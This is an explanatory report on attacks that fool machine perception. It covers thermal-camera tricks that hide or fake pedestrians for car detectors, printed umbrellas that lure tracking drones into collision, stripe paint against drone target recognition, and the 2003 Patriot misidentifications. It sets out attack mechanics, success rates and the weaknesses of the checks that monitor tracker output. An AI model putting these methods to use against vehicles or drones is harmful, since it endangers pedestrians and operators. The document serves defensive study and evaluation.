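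Attackers can also exploit the way a thermal camera calibrates itself. The camera's pixels drift, so it recalculates a correction for each one every few minutes, using a method that relies on the view changing. If a hot shape stays in the same place, the camera treats it as drift and corrects for it. A negative of the shape then appears in the picture, sometimes minutes after the heat source has gone. If this negative resembles a person, the detector falsely reports a pedestrian. Reflections inside the lens can also produce a ghost image of a hot object elsewhere in the picture.

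The researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car, drove it at 40 km/h and ran three detectors on the recorded images. With two of the cameras, the detectors missed a real pedestrian 93 to 100 per cent of the time. The rate was lower with the third, at 43 to 78 per cent, perhaps because the manufacturer scales the image differently. The calibration attack produced false pedestrians at least 91.8, 83.6 and 55.1 per cent of the time on the three cameras.

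These rates are for detectors working on recorded images, and the team did not measure whether a car would brake or hit anyone. In some tests they set one camera to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, which favours the attack. Most of their heat sources were small and stood within a few metres of the camera. The lens ghosts fooled the detectors 61 to 100 per cent of the time when the heat source stood at a fixed distance from the camera. In the only test with a moving vehicle, at 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to between 24 and 76 per cent, depending on the detector.

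The attack needs no access to the thermal camera, and ordinary hot objects such as exhaust pipes might accidentally cause the same faults. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) quotes Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, as saying that the data are "pretty much already manipulated" by the time a car or drone uses them. The software that uses the data has no clean copy to compare them with.

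### What sensor fusion changes

The usual defense against an attack on one sensor is to check it against the others. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a car has three sensors and brakes when at least *k* of them report an obstacle. An attacker then has to fool *k* sensors to create a phantom obstacle, or silence 4 − *k* to hide a real one. If one report is enough to brake, a single false echo stops the car, but hiding a pedestrian means defeating all three sensors. If all three must agree, phantoms are harder to produce, but an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding one sensor. With three sensors, a designer who changes *k* to make one attack harder therefore makes the other easier.

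Modern fusion software usually feeds all the readings into a neural network that has learned how much weight to give each, rather than counting votes like this. A strong false signal can then outweigh an accurate one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and ordinary images, leaving the ordinary images untouched. Fusion helped against the false pedestrians from the calibration attack, which fooled thermal-only detectors up to 93.9 per cent of the time but the two fused networks at most 56.4 and 69.7 per cent of the time. It did little against the lens ghosts, which still succeeded up to 98.0 and 91.1 per cent of the time.

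In the test where heat hid pedestrians, both networks started with a detection score (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.94. The score fell by 0.31 for one network and by 0.80 for the other. Both still had an unaffected ordinary image, so a second sensor evidently does not guarantee that the software will use it well.

Thermal attacks are most dangerous in the dark. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of these attacks, warns that driving software often gives the thermal camera more weight when the ordinary image loses contrast. This is normally sensible because the ordinary camera detects little at night, but it leaves the car relying on one sensor with nothing useful to check it against, so a false heat signal can determine how the car responds.

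An attacker could also try to make the same false object appear in the data from two sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching cars and pedestrians into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded street scenes. The detector identified 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5 per cent. It detected 176 of the 200 cars, with an average confidence score of 0.75, and 166 of the 200 pedestrians, with an average score of 0.56.

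This supports a narrower conclusion than Khan and Hasan's claim that agreement between sensors can defeat fusion. They did not run the same test with false LiDAR points alone, so it is unclear how much the matching camera image contributed. They built on PointPillars, which was originally a LiDAR detector and might have accepted many of the phantoms without the image. They also copied the phantoms from recordings of real cars and people, so the detector was in effect recognising real data in the wrong place.

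The whole experiment was digital. On a street, the attacker would have to line up two false signals on the same spot, within a fraction of a second, while the car moved. Khan and Hasan acknowledge this and leave physical testing to future work.

### Why a third camera may not help

Engineers sometimes justify extra sensors with a simple calculation. Suppose a car has three cameras and can drive safely with any one of them. Each camera fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same trip is

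(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000

or once in a billion trips. But cameras of the same type also fail for shared reasons, such as frost, low sun or a software fault. Suppose 5 per cent of each camera's failures have a common cause that disables all three. The chance of losing every camera is then about

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

which is 50,000 times higher. The independent failures add less than one in a billion to this. A fourth camera of the same type would make them rarer still, but the figure would stay at about 1 in 20,000.

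A deliberate attacker is a common cause of failure, meaning a single cause that disables several sensors together. Someone with a tin of paint will cover all three cameras, however reliable each of them is. If this happens on one trip in 5,000, the chance of losing every camera rises to 1 in 4,000. Making each camera ten times more reliable would reduce that only to about 1 in 4,900. The frequency of attacks can also change quickly, as it did in San Francisco once people learned that a traffic cone would stop a robotaxi.

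Different kinds of sensor offer more protection than extra copies of the same one. If mixing them cut the share of common-cause failures from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, accidental failure of all three would fall to about 1 in 200,000 trips. Mixing them would also make an attack harder, because ordinary paint blocks cameras and LiDAR but has little effect on radar. However, a car left with only radar cannot read a traffic light, so it may be able to do little more than stop carefully.

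### From a fooled detector to a crash

Zhang and colleagues traced published attacks from the sensor to the vehicle's movement and examined what each step requires for the attack to succeed. In the shortest sequences, a false obstacle directly ahead can cause braking, or a hidden one can cause a collision. A false satellite position can take a car off the road if the car gives it more weight than its other position estimates. In all these attacks, the error usually has to remain after sensor fusion and last for several frames. A false or hidden obstacle also has to be close to the car, which gives the attacker more to falsify because nearby objects fill more of the image and return more LiDAR points.

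Other errors cause harm only in particular situations. A wrong prediction about another car is dangerous if that car is about to cross the attacked vehicle's path, and delayed detection matters more when the two are approaching each other quickly. Some attacks would fail on particular driving software. In one published experiment, objects placed around a parked car made an approaching vehicle's software predict that the car would move, and the vehicle braked. The same attack should not work on Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, because Apollo does not predict the paths of objects that are barely moving.

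Later processing steps can also magnify an error, so a short and fairly crude one can do more damage than the detector's score suggests. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software dropped the car, began tracking a supposed motorcycle and had too little history to predict its path. In another test they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

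For most published attacks, nobody knows which of these outcomes to expect. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in their survey had been tested with sensor fusion. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars and also found limited testing, with most studies relying on recorded data or simulation and only some including a physical test.

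Of the recent experiments described here, the robot-arm tests provide the clearest evidence of physical misbehaviour. Cao's team used a simulator to study the effects on driving decisions. The thermal-camera and coordinated-phantom experiments tested only the detector, so their success rates do not measure how often crashes would occur.

### Defences with measured gains

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report the largest improvements, with a separate remedy for each fault in the thermal cameras. To stop a hot object from hiding people, their software excludes sudden spikes of heat from the calculation that assigns shades of grey. This cut the loss in detection performance from 50 per cent to 4 per cent. In outdoor tests with a heat source next to a pedestrian, the detector found the person 96.3 per cent of the time at 20 metres and every time at 10 metres or less.

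To counter false pedestrians created by calibration, the software stops correcting any pixel whose correction keeps rising for too long. The team tested whether this would also affect a real person who stands still. Someone stood in front of the camera for five minutes, and the detector still recognised them with 92 per cent confidence.

The remedy for lens ghosts dims the part of the image where a ghost would appear, and it removed every ghost in the outdoor tests. But it could also dim a real pedestrian standing there, and an attacker who knew about the filter might try to use it to hide someone. The team checked that normal body heat does not trigger the filter, but that check does not address the risk of hiding a pedestrian.

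The University of Florida group tells manufacturers what it finds, but Rampazzi does not expect to hear back, because the companies tend to keep their image processing secret. So outsiders will find it hard to tell whether cameras on sale have the fixes.

Lu and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a model is trained on disrupted images as well as clean ones. Before this training, their weakest model, OpenVLA, completed none of the tasks in one simulated set when medium-strength ultrasound blurred its camera images. Afterwards it completed 66.6 per cent. Its success on clean images fell by about three percentage points, which seems an acceptable loss. The gain was much smaller for some other attacks. When interference cut up the frames, success on the same tasks rose only from 0.6 to 3.4 per cent, presumably because too much of the picture was missing.

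The team trained and tested the models on the same six kinds of camera attack, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform under other kinds. The results also come from the simulator, which had already overestimated how well these models would perform on the real arm. Repeating the physical trials with the retrained models would be more informative than further gains in simulation.

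Most attack studies offer less than this. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate that about three-quarters of the 48 studies they reviewed propose no defence or only a narrow one. However, they also count 16 studies with defences for several sensors, which would put the share nearer two-thirds. Many studies recommend sensor fusion without testing it against the attack they describe.

Checks for physical consistency are promising because they do not depend on recognising a particular attack. A solid object should block the LiDAR's view of whatever is behind it, and a real car cannot appear from nowhere or jump sideways between frames. Zhang and colleagues expect such checks to work best outdoors, where the surroundings have many details to compare. They are much less useful against paint, because a car with every lens covered has almost nothing to compare.

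## Umbrellas and striped trucks against drones

Some consumer drones can follow a person without anyone steering them. The user marks the person on a screen, and the drone keeps them centered in the picture and stays the same distance away. Hobbyists film themselves this way. Police forces use drones with the same function to follow suspects, and stalkers can misuse it.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person holding a specially printed umbrella can make such a drone fly towards them, sometimes close enough to catch it in a net or knock it down. The team, at the University of California, Irvine, presented the attack at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026. Earlier attacks on tracking software mostly made it lose the target, which an operator could then select again, whereas someone who pulls the drone in can remove it for good.

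### How a drone judges distance from a picture

The tracking software stores a reference picture of the person from the moment the user marked them. It compares each new frame with this picture, proposes several boxes where the person might be, and picks the one with the highest confidence score. A second program steers the drone to keep the box in the centre of the frame, and moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size.

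Size can stand in for distance because things look smaller from further away. An object of size *s* at distance *d* takes up

*p* = *fs*/*d*

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 142 pixels high at 12 metres and 71 pixels high at 24 metres. The drone doesn't need to know the person's height. It only has to remember that the box was 142 pixels high at the start, and to fly forwards whenever the box gets smaller. Box size is thus a proxy for distance, and it works as long as the box fits the person.

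When the person opens the printed umbrella towards the drone, the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead. To the software, a smaller box means that the person has walked away, so the drone flies forwards until the box is back to its original size. Let *u* be the width of the umbrella, *h* the person's height, *r* the share of the umbrella's width that the box covers, and *D* the starting distance. The drone should stop at

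*d* = *r* × (*u*/*h*) × *D*

A drone that started at 12 metres will stop at about 4.2 metres if the umbrella is 1.2 metres wide, the person is 1.7 metres tall and the box covers half the umbrella.

A pattern that always shrinks the box by the same proportion therefore pulls the drone to a new distance and leaves it there. The box would have to shrink to about 6 per cent of the umbrella's width to bring this drone within half a metre. The team designed some of its patterns to shrink the box gradually. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up finer detail in the print, and the tracker locks onto smaller and smaller parts of it.

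The pattern also has to keep the confidence score high, because the flight software ignores boxes with low scores. Since a high score doesn't trigger a fallback, the umbrella is a clear example of sensor deception.

### Tests on known trackers and on commercial drones

Xie and colleagues first attacked four tracking models whose workings they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone forwards by hand until the box returned to its original size. The trials covered seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres and six combinations of model and pattern. Every trial ended within 9 metres, which the team takes as the range of a net gun. Some trials also started within that range, which makes the result less impressive. If the seven distances were evenly spaced, four of them were 9 metres or less.

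The collision results are more informative. The two gradual patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, and the four ordinary patterns never did, much as the formula predicts. But a hand-carried drone has no momentum and no collision avoidance, so these trials measure only where the software would send the drone, rather than where it would end up.

The team then flew three commercial drones without knowing how their software worked, ten times each:

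| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

Six successes in only ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent, so the difference between the Neo and the HoverAir may be chance. The flights do show that the attack can work on drones that people can buy.

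The Mini 4 Pro never came near a collision, and in seven flights out of ten it did not get within half its starting distance. The two lighter drones had to cover only a metre and a half. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack some of the Mini's checks on the tracker's output and hit the umbrella because they followed the shrunken box at speed. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, adds that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing on board to check its camera against.

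Only one of the team's patterns worked on the commercial drones. It contained a shape resembling a standing person and was not one of the gradual patterns. In digital tests on models other than the one they were made for, the gradual patterns scored 4.0 per cent on average and the others 13.1 per cent. So the patterns that could pull a drone all the way to a collision were the least likely to work on an unfamiliar drone. To make such a pattern work on a particular drone, an attacker would probably have to buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its software.

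To check that the pattern was responsible, the researchers repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the three drones reacted. Another printed umbrella, with a mix of light and dark similar to the pattern's, also failed. The headline of Magill (2026), *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, is therefore misleading, because the umbrella that most people own does nothing. The $20 price also excludes the work of computing a pattern, for which the team filmed nearly 12,000 frames of training video.

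A pattern does not have to match one person or place, however. In digital tests with a new person in a new location, the gradual patterns scored 34.0 per cent on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for an umbrella printed with a photograph of someone the drone might be following. These scores average over strict and lenient definitions of success, so they are useful for comparing patterns but do not measure how often a real drone would come closer.

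UC Irvine (2026) quotes Xie as saying that the use of such drones in public or for law enforcement "should be reconsidered" if they are so easy to control. The experiments support this only in part. The team tested no police or border drones, and its study concentrates on tracking within 20 metres. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. Few people would notice a drone that far away, so they would be unlikely to point an umbrella at it.

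### What the makers said and what might help

The researchers reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed receiving the findings but would not comment on the uses described "as our products are not intended for military purposes". This doesn't address the researchers' concern, which is mainly about police work and stalking. DJI did not say whether it would change its tracking software, and the article includes no reply from HoverAir.

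The team weakened two software defences that check whether the tracker's output is physically plausible. PercepGuard tests whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It raised the alarm for 60.7 per cent of the basic attacks, but for only 2.8 per cent once the team had redesigned the pattern to keep the box person-shaped. VOGUES compares the tracker with separate software that estimates body posture. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent. It also raised the alarm 66.3 per cent of the time for an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that relied on it would have trouble following people who carry umbrellas.

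Both checks use the same camera image as the tracker, so the attacker controls everything they compare. A depth sensor would measure the distance separately. DroneXL also suggests satellite positioning, but this would not be enough alone because it would only show that the drone had moved forwards, as it would if it were following someone who really was walking away.

The drone might check distance better using its own height and the downward angle of its camera. At a height of 5 metres, the camera points down about 24 degrees at someone 11 metres away along the ground, and about 51 degrees when they are 4 metres away. If the angle steepens while the box suggests a constant distance, something is wrong. Hills would cause errors, but a rough estimate could be enough to stop a drone well short of a collision. Stopping it before it comes within 9 metres of a net would take more precision.

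### Stripes on supply trucks

Around the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two designs, one striped like a zebra and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels.

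At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply routes far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that draws on The Telegraph, reports that American-made Hornet drones were doing serious damage between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the line. Tochnyi, a monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The Hornet's software was trained to recognise targets using thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, it can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change, so one operator can supervise several drones.

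Newdick compares the stripes to the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle paint made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's range, course and speed through a periscope, but it did not hide the ship. The umbrella is more like dazzle paint than the stripes are, because it also causes an error in distance. The stripes seem intended to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

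### Search, recognition and final approach

A drone looking for trucks first searches an area for anything that might be a vehicle. The software then tries to recognise what it has found, and an operator may approve the strike. In the final approach, the drone steers into the vehicle. Newdick thinks the paint is for the autonomous search, when the software has to find and recognise the truck without help, not for the final approach.

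This makes sense if the drone's final approach relies on a tracker like those in the umbrella tests. Such a tracker compares each frame with a reference picture of this particular truck, stripes included, so it does not have to recognize trucks in general. Bold stripes may even make the truck easier to follow.

Recognition is more vulnerable because it depends on the pictures in the training data. The software learns to associate shapes, textures, colours and markings with each kind of target, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of comments by Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage, so the software learns to use that paint as one of the signs of a target. Stripes push a truck "out of distribution", says Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin in his Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*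 (2026). This means the truck no longer resembles the examples from which the software learned.

A simplified model shows how this can happen even when the truck's outline remains clear. Suppose the software adds up points for evidence and converts the total *z* into a score of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). It gives 2 points for the outline of a truck, 1.5 for army green and 1 for familiar markings, and subtracts 2.5 because most objects it scans are not army trucks. An ordinary army truck then has a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. If paint hides the green and the markings, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. If the threshold is 0.5, the software no longer classifies the vehicle as an army truck.

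Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the striped truck, but a civilian lorry with the same outline and no army green or markings also scores 0.38. Colour helped separate army trucks from civilian ones, so without it the software must either miss the striped trucks or flag many civilian lorries. A real neural network combines evidence in far more complicated ways, but the same trade-off applies if it has learned to rely on paint.

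### Heat and human operators

Newdick notes that infrared sensors may have no trouble with the striped patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication that Vesti.bg quotes, suggests that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the paint. In strong sunshine, dark stripes can get warmer than white ones, so a faint pattern may still show up. The engine's heat would be visible either way, unless the Russians also add thermal camouflage.

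A person watching ordinary video will recognise a striped truck at once, and probably from further away than a green one. This matters because people still take part in the attacks. Brave1, a defence innovation platform backed by the Ukrainian government, said that a human always authorises drone strikes. The Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that remote operators still flew battlefield drones, though it predicted that AI would take over more of the work. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet may be able to find and strike targets by itself, in which case nobody could correct a recognition error.

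The paint could work even with an operator if the operator relies on the software to direct their attention. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of green trucks and 30 per cent of striped ones. An operator watching one drone spots half of the green trucks that the software misses and 80 per cent of the missed striped ones, because the stripes stand out. Together, the operator and software find 95 per cent of the green trucks and 86 per cent of the striped ones, so the paint hardly helps. If the operator watches six drones and spots only a sixth as many of the missed trucks, the combined figures fall to 91 per cent for green trucks and 39 per cent for striped ones. These invented figures suggest that the paint becomes more useful as each operator supervises more drones.

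### No published measurement

The coverage from June and July 2026 includes no measurements of the stripes' effect, either from the battlefield or from a test on a comparable detector. Experts explain why the paint could work, and people on both sides offer opinions about whether it does.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his side would keep burning the trucks whatever the Russians painted on them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he would have reason to say this even if the paint were causing problems for his drones. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes the Russian military channel Military Informant as thinking the stripes unlikely to affect current drone software,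 though the channel added that only practice would show whether they did. Its doubts are a little more persuasive than Kolesnyk's claim, because it has no obvious interest in belittling its own side's camouflage.

Measuring the paint's effect on the battlefield would be hard. If drones hit 10 per cent of green trucks in a month and 5 per cent of striped ones, researchers would need records of more than 400 trucks of each kind to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to account for routes, because commanders may paint the trucks they send on the most dangerous roads. Running a detector on pictures of striped and green trucks would be far easier, and would at least show whether the paint can defeat that detector.

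### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers parked with old tyres on their wings. Newdick's publication, TWZ, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored images of a target.

In a September 2024 talk about AI and data, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models struggle to identify a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. TWZ treats this as confirmation of its theory. Moore's remark confirms that the trick can work on some software, but she gave no test results, and the remark doesn't establish that tyres ever saved a bomber.

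Military interest in such tricks is older than either episode. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), compiled for an American defence inquiry, lists options including masking, flooding a sensor with light and displaying images designed to confuse recognition software.

The tyres, the stripes and the umbrella all show software something unlike what it was trained on or has stored. The umbrella is much more precise because the researchers computed its pattern against a particular model, adjusting the print according to how the tracker responded. This let them choose which error the tracker made. Nobody has reported that the Russians computed their stripes this way. A pattern chosen by eye may lower a recognition score, but the painters cannot know by how much, and it might not affect some software at all.

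The umbrella that fooled the commercial drones also had a familiar pattern, which looked like a small standing person. The trackers may have detected a person's shape, but at the wrong size. More training on strange patterns would do less to prevent this kind of error, because a printed person resembles a real one.

### How long a new pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life". Ukrainian developers need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain their software, but the Russians can then change the pattern. The swirling design may already be such a change. Brave1 told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting.

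How well the paint protects the trucks depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose the Russians need *P* days to repaint their trucks, the Ukrainians need *R* days to retrain and update their drones, and each side starts when the other has finished. The paint then works for *R* days out of every *R* + *P*. If repainting takes a week and retraining takes two, the trucks are protected two-thirds of the time. If retraining takes only two days, this falls to 22 per cent. No source reports how long either step takes.

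Retraining could also break the cycle. Newdick notes that developers can train recognition software quickly in a digital environment. They could generate trucks with thousands of random patterns to teach the software to ignore paint and rely on shape. A new pattern would then protect a truck much less. Newdick is unsure how hard it would be to handle an unlimited variety of patterns. Moore warned that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on such problems and gain very little once the next pattern arrived.

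Developers could instead train the software to recognise stripes. As Newdick observes, nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so the paint would identify the truck as Russian. But drones target these trucks far behind the front, where there may be civilian traffic. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 report, a specialist named Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. If there are 100 civilian vehicles for every striped truck, software that catches 95 per cent of the trucks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles will flag slightly more civilian vehicles than trucks.

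### What each side pays

The Hornet costs about $4,600, according to Vesti.bg, but the coverage gives no price for painting a truck or retraining the software.

Paint is cheap enough that the Russians could reasonably use it without knowing whether it works. If painting a truck costs $100 and losing one costs $50,000, the paint pays for itself by reducing the truck's chance of destruction by 0.2 percentage points. The Russians' use of paint is therefore poor evidence that it works. The main risk is that stripes make the truck easier for a human operator to spot, which could easily cancel out so small a gain.

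The cost of keeping up is less favourable to the painters, because they have to repaint every truck each time the pattern stops working, whereas developers can retrain the software once and copy it to every drone. Repainting 1,000 trucks at $100 each costs $100,000 and takes drivers and vehicles away from their work.

Defending against the umbrella attack may cost more than carrying it out. A manufacturer can update the tracking software on drones it has already sold, but a software update cannot add a depth sensor. DroneXL argues that a proper fix may mean redesigning tracking from the sensors up, and that even checks against existing sensors are difficult on small, light drones. To defeat new software, an attacker needs only another printed umbrella, though finding a pattern that works against that software could take far more effort than the printing.

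## Patriot in 2003: aircraft classified as missiles

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. Although nobody had attacked the sensors, the system never received the signal that should have identified the first aircraft, and it treated the missing signal as a sign of an enemy.

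That aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry into its loss. Early on 23 March, local time, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 kilometres) when the missile struck. He and his navigator died instantly.

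### From a radar track to a missile symbol

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A radar measures an object's distance, direction and speed, and repeated measurements give its course, height and rate of descent. Patriot's computer classifies the object by comparing these values with stored criteria for different threats. One such threat is the anti-radiation missile, which would home in on the crew's own radar.

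Patriot classified a target as an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The profile is a sensible criterion because a missile homing on a radar flies quickly towards it and descends. But a jet does the same if its approach to an airfield points at the radar. ZG710 met the criteria as it started to descend.

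The Board called the criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It did not publish the thresholds, so the figures in this example are invented. One missile flies at 200 to 350 metres per second and descends at 3 to 15 degrees, while another flies at 600 to 900 metres per second and dives at 30 to 60 degrees. A jet descending at 220 metres per second and 4 degrees fits the first missile's profile but not the second's. If the enemy has only the second missile, a rule written for it would exclude the jet, but a rule covering both would classify the jet as a missile.

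The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A tighter rule could miss a weapon that intelligence had overlooked, but that risk seems to have been small here. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, says nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area.

### What a missing reply proves

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can't confirm that it is hostile. The aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may be broken, or the station may lack the right codes.

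Both of these faults were present that night. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 signal but got no answer. The Board concluded that ZG710's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and found no firm evidence that it had replied to anyone during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches, but certain power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could not use it if they did not know their IFF had failed.

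The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board counted this as a contributory factor too. But loading the codes would have made no difference if the power fault had disabled both modes.

The software classified an aircraft as a missile only if the flight profile fit and the aircraft sent no Mode 4 reply. The dead transponder therefore had the same effect as sensor denial. The software treated missing information as evidence for "missile" instead of recording the uncertainty. By contrast, the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Any rule for recognising combatants would also have to allow for missing information.

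How much silence proves depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. It put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy ballistic missiles at 4,000 to 1. Take that ratio, and assume that every missile fits the flight profile but only one jet in 100 does, and that one jet in 20 fails to reply. The odds that a silent track with the right profile is a missile are then

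(1/4,000) × 100 × 20 = 1/2

which means a probability of one in three. If only one jet in 1,000 failed to reply, the odds would rise to 25 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. The crew would have the same symbol on the screen either way. Asking again would hardly help, because a dead transponder stays silent however often it is interrogated.

The failure rates in this calculation are invented, and the ratio probably makes the software look better than it was. The ratio is based on ballistic missiles, which Iraq did fire, whereas the only target that US Patriot units engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

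### The minute before launch

The symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, gives a much shorter time of less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He may have been measuring from a later point, such as when the system recommended an engagement. The Board's figure is better supported because its investigators had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

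Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the Board found that the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the crew, and they had little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise an aircraft without a working IFF as friendly.

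The Army also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board described this crew as fully trained, but said the training had covered generic threats, with little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to spotting false alarms. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database calls the same crew inexperienced. Both descriptions may be true, since soldiers can complete their training without having handled many ambiguous tracks.

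American and British officials explained the loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the Tornado's planned route. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because the failed transponder alone would only have left ZG710 unidentified. Patriot classified it as a missile because it met the classification criteria.

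### The F/A-18 and the false track

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report strengthened the belief that the aircraft was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

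Central Command did not explain how the operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says the missile was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and while searching for the nonexistent missile it found White's aircraft.

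If interference caused the error, it resembled sensor deception, though no one was trying to deceive the radar. The second battery's report was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference can affect two radars at once, much as low sun can affect every camera on a car.

The Army had some warning of false tracks. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who was embedded before the invasion with the unit that shot White down, describes repeated alarms over missiles that did not exist. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the war, but nobody told units in Kuwait. His account of the shootdown relies on unnamed soldiers. He says the unit's data recorders were not working, so it may be impossible to establish exactly what the radars registered.

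### Nominal and effective supervision

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. People sit at the controls in both modes. American policy on such systems has long required "positive human control", but Hawley notes that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that officials may think "a warm body" at the console satisfies it.

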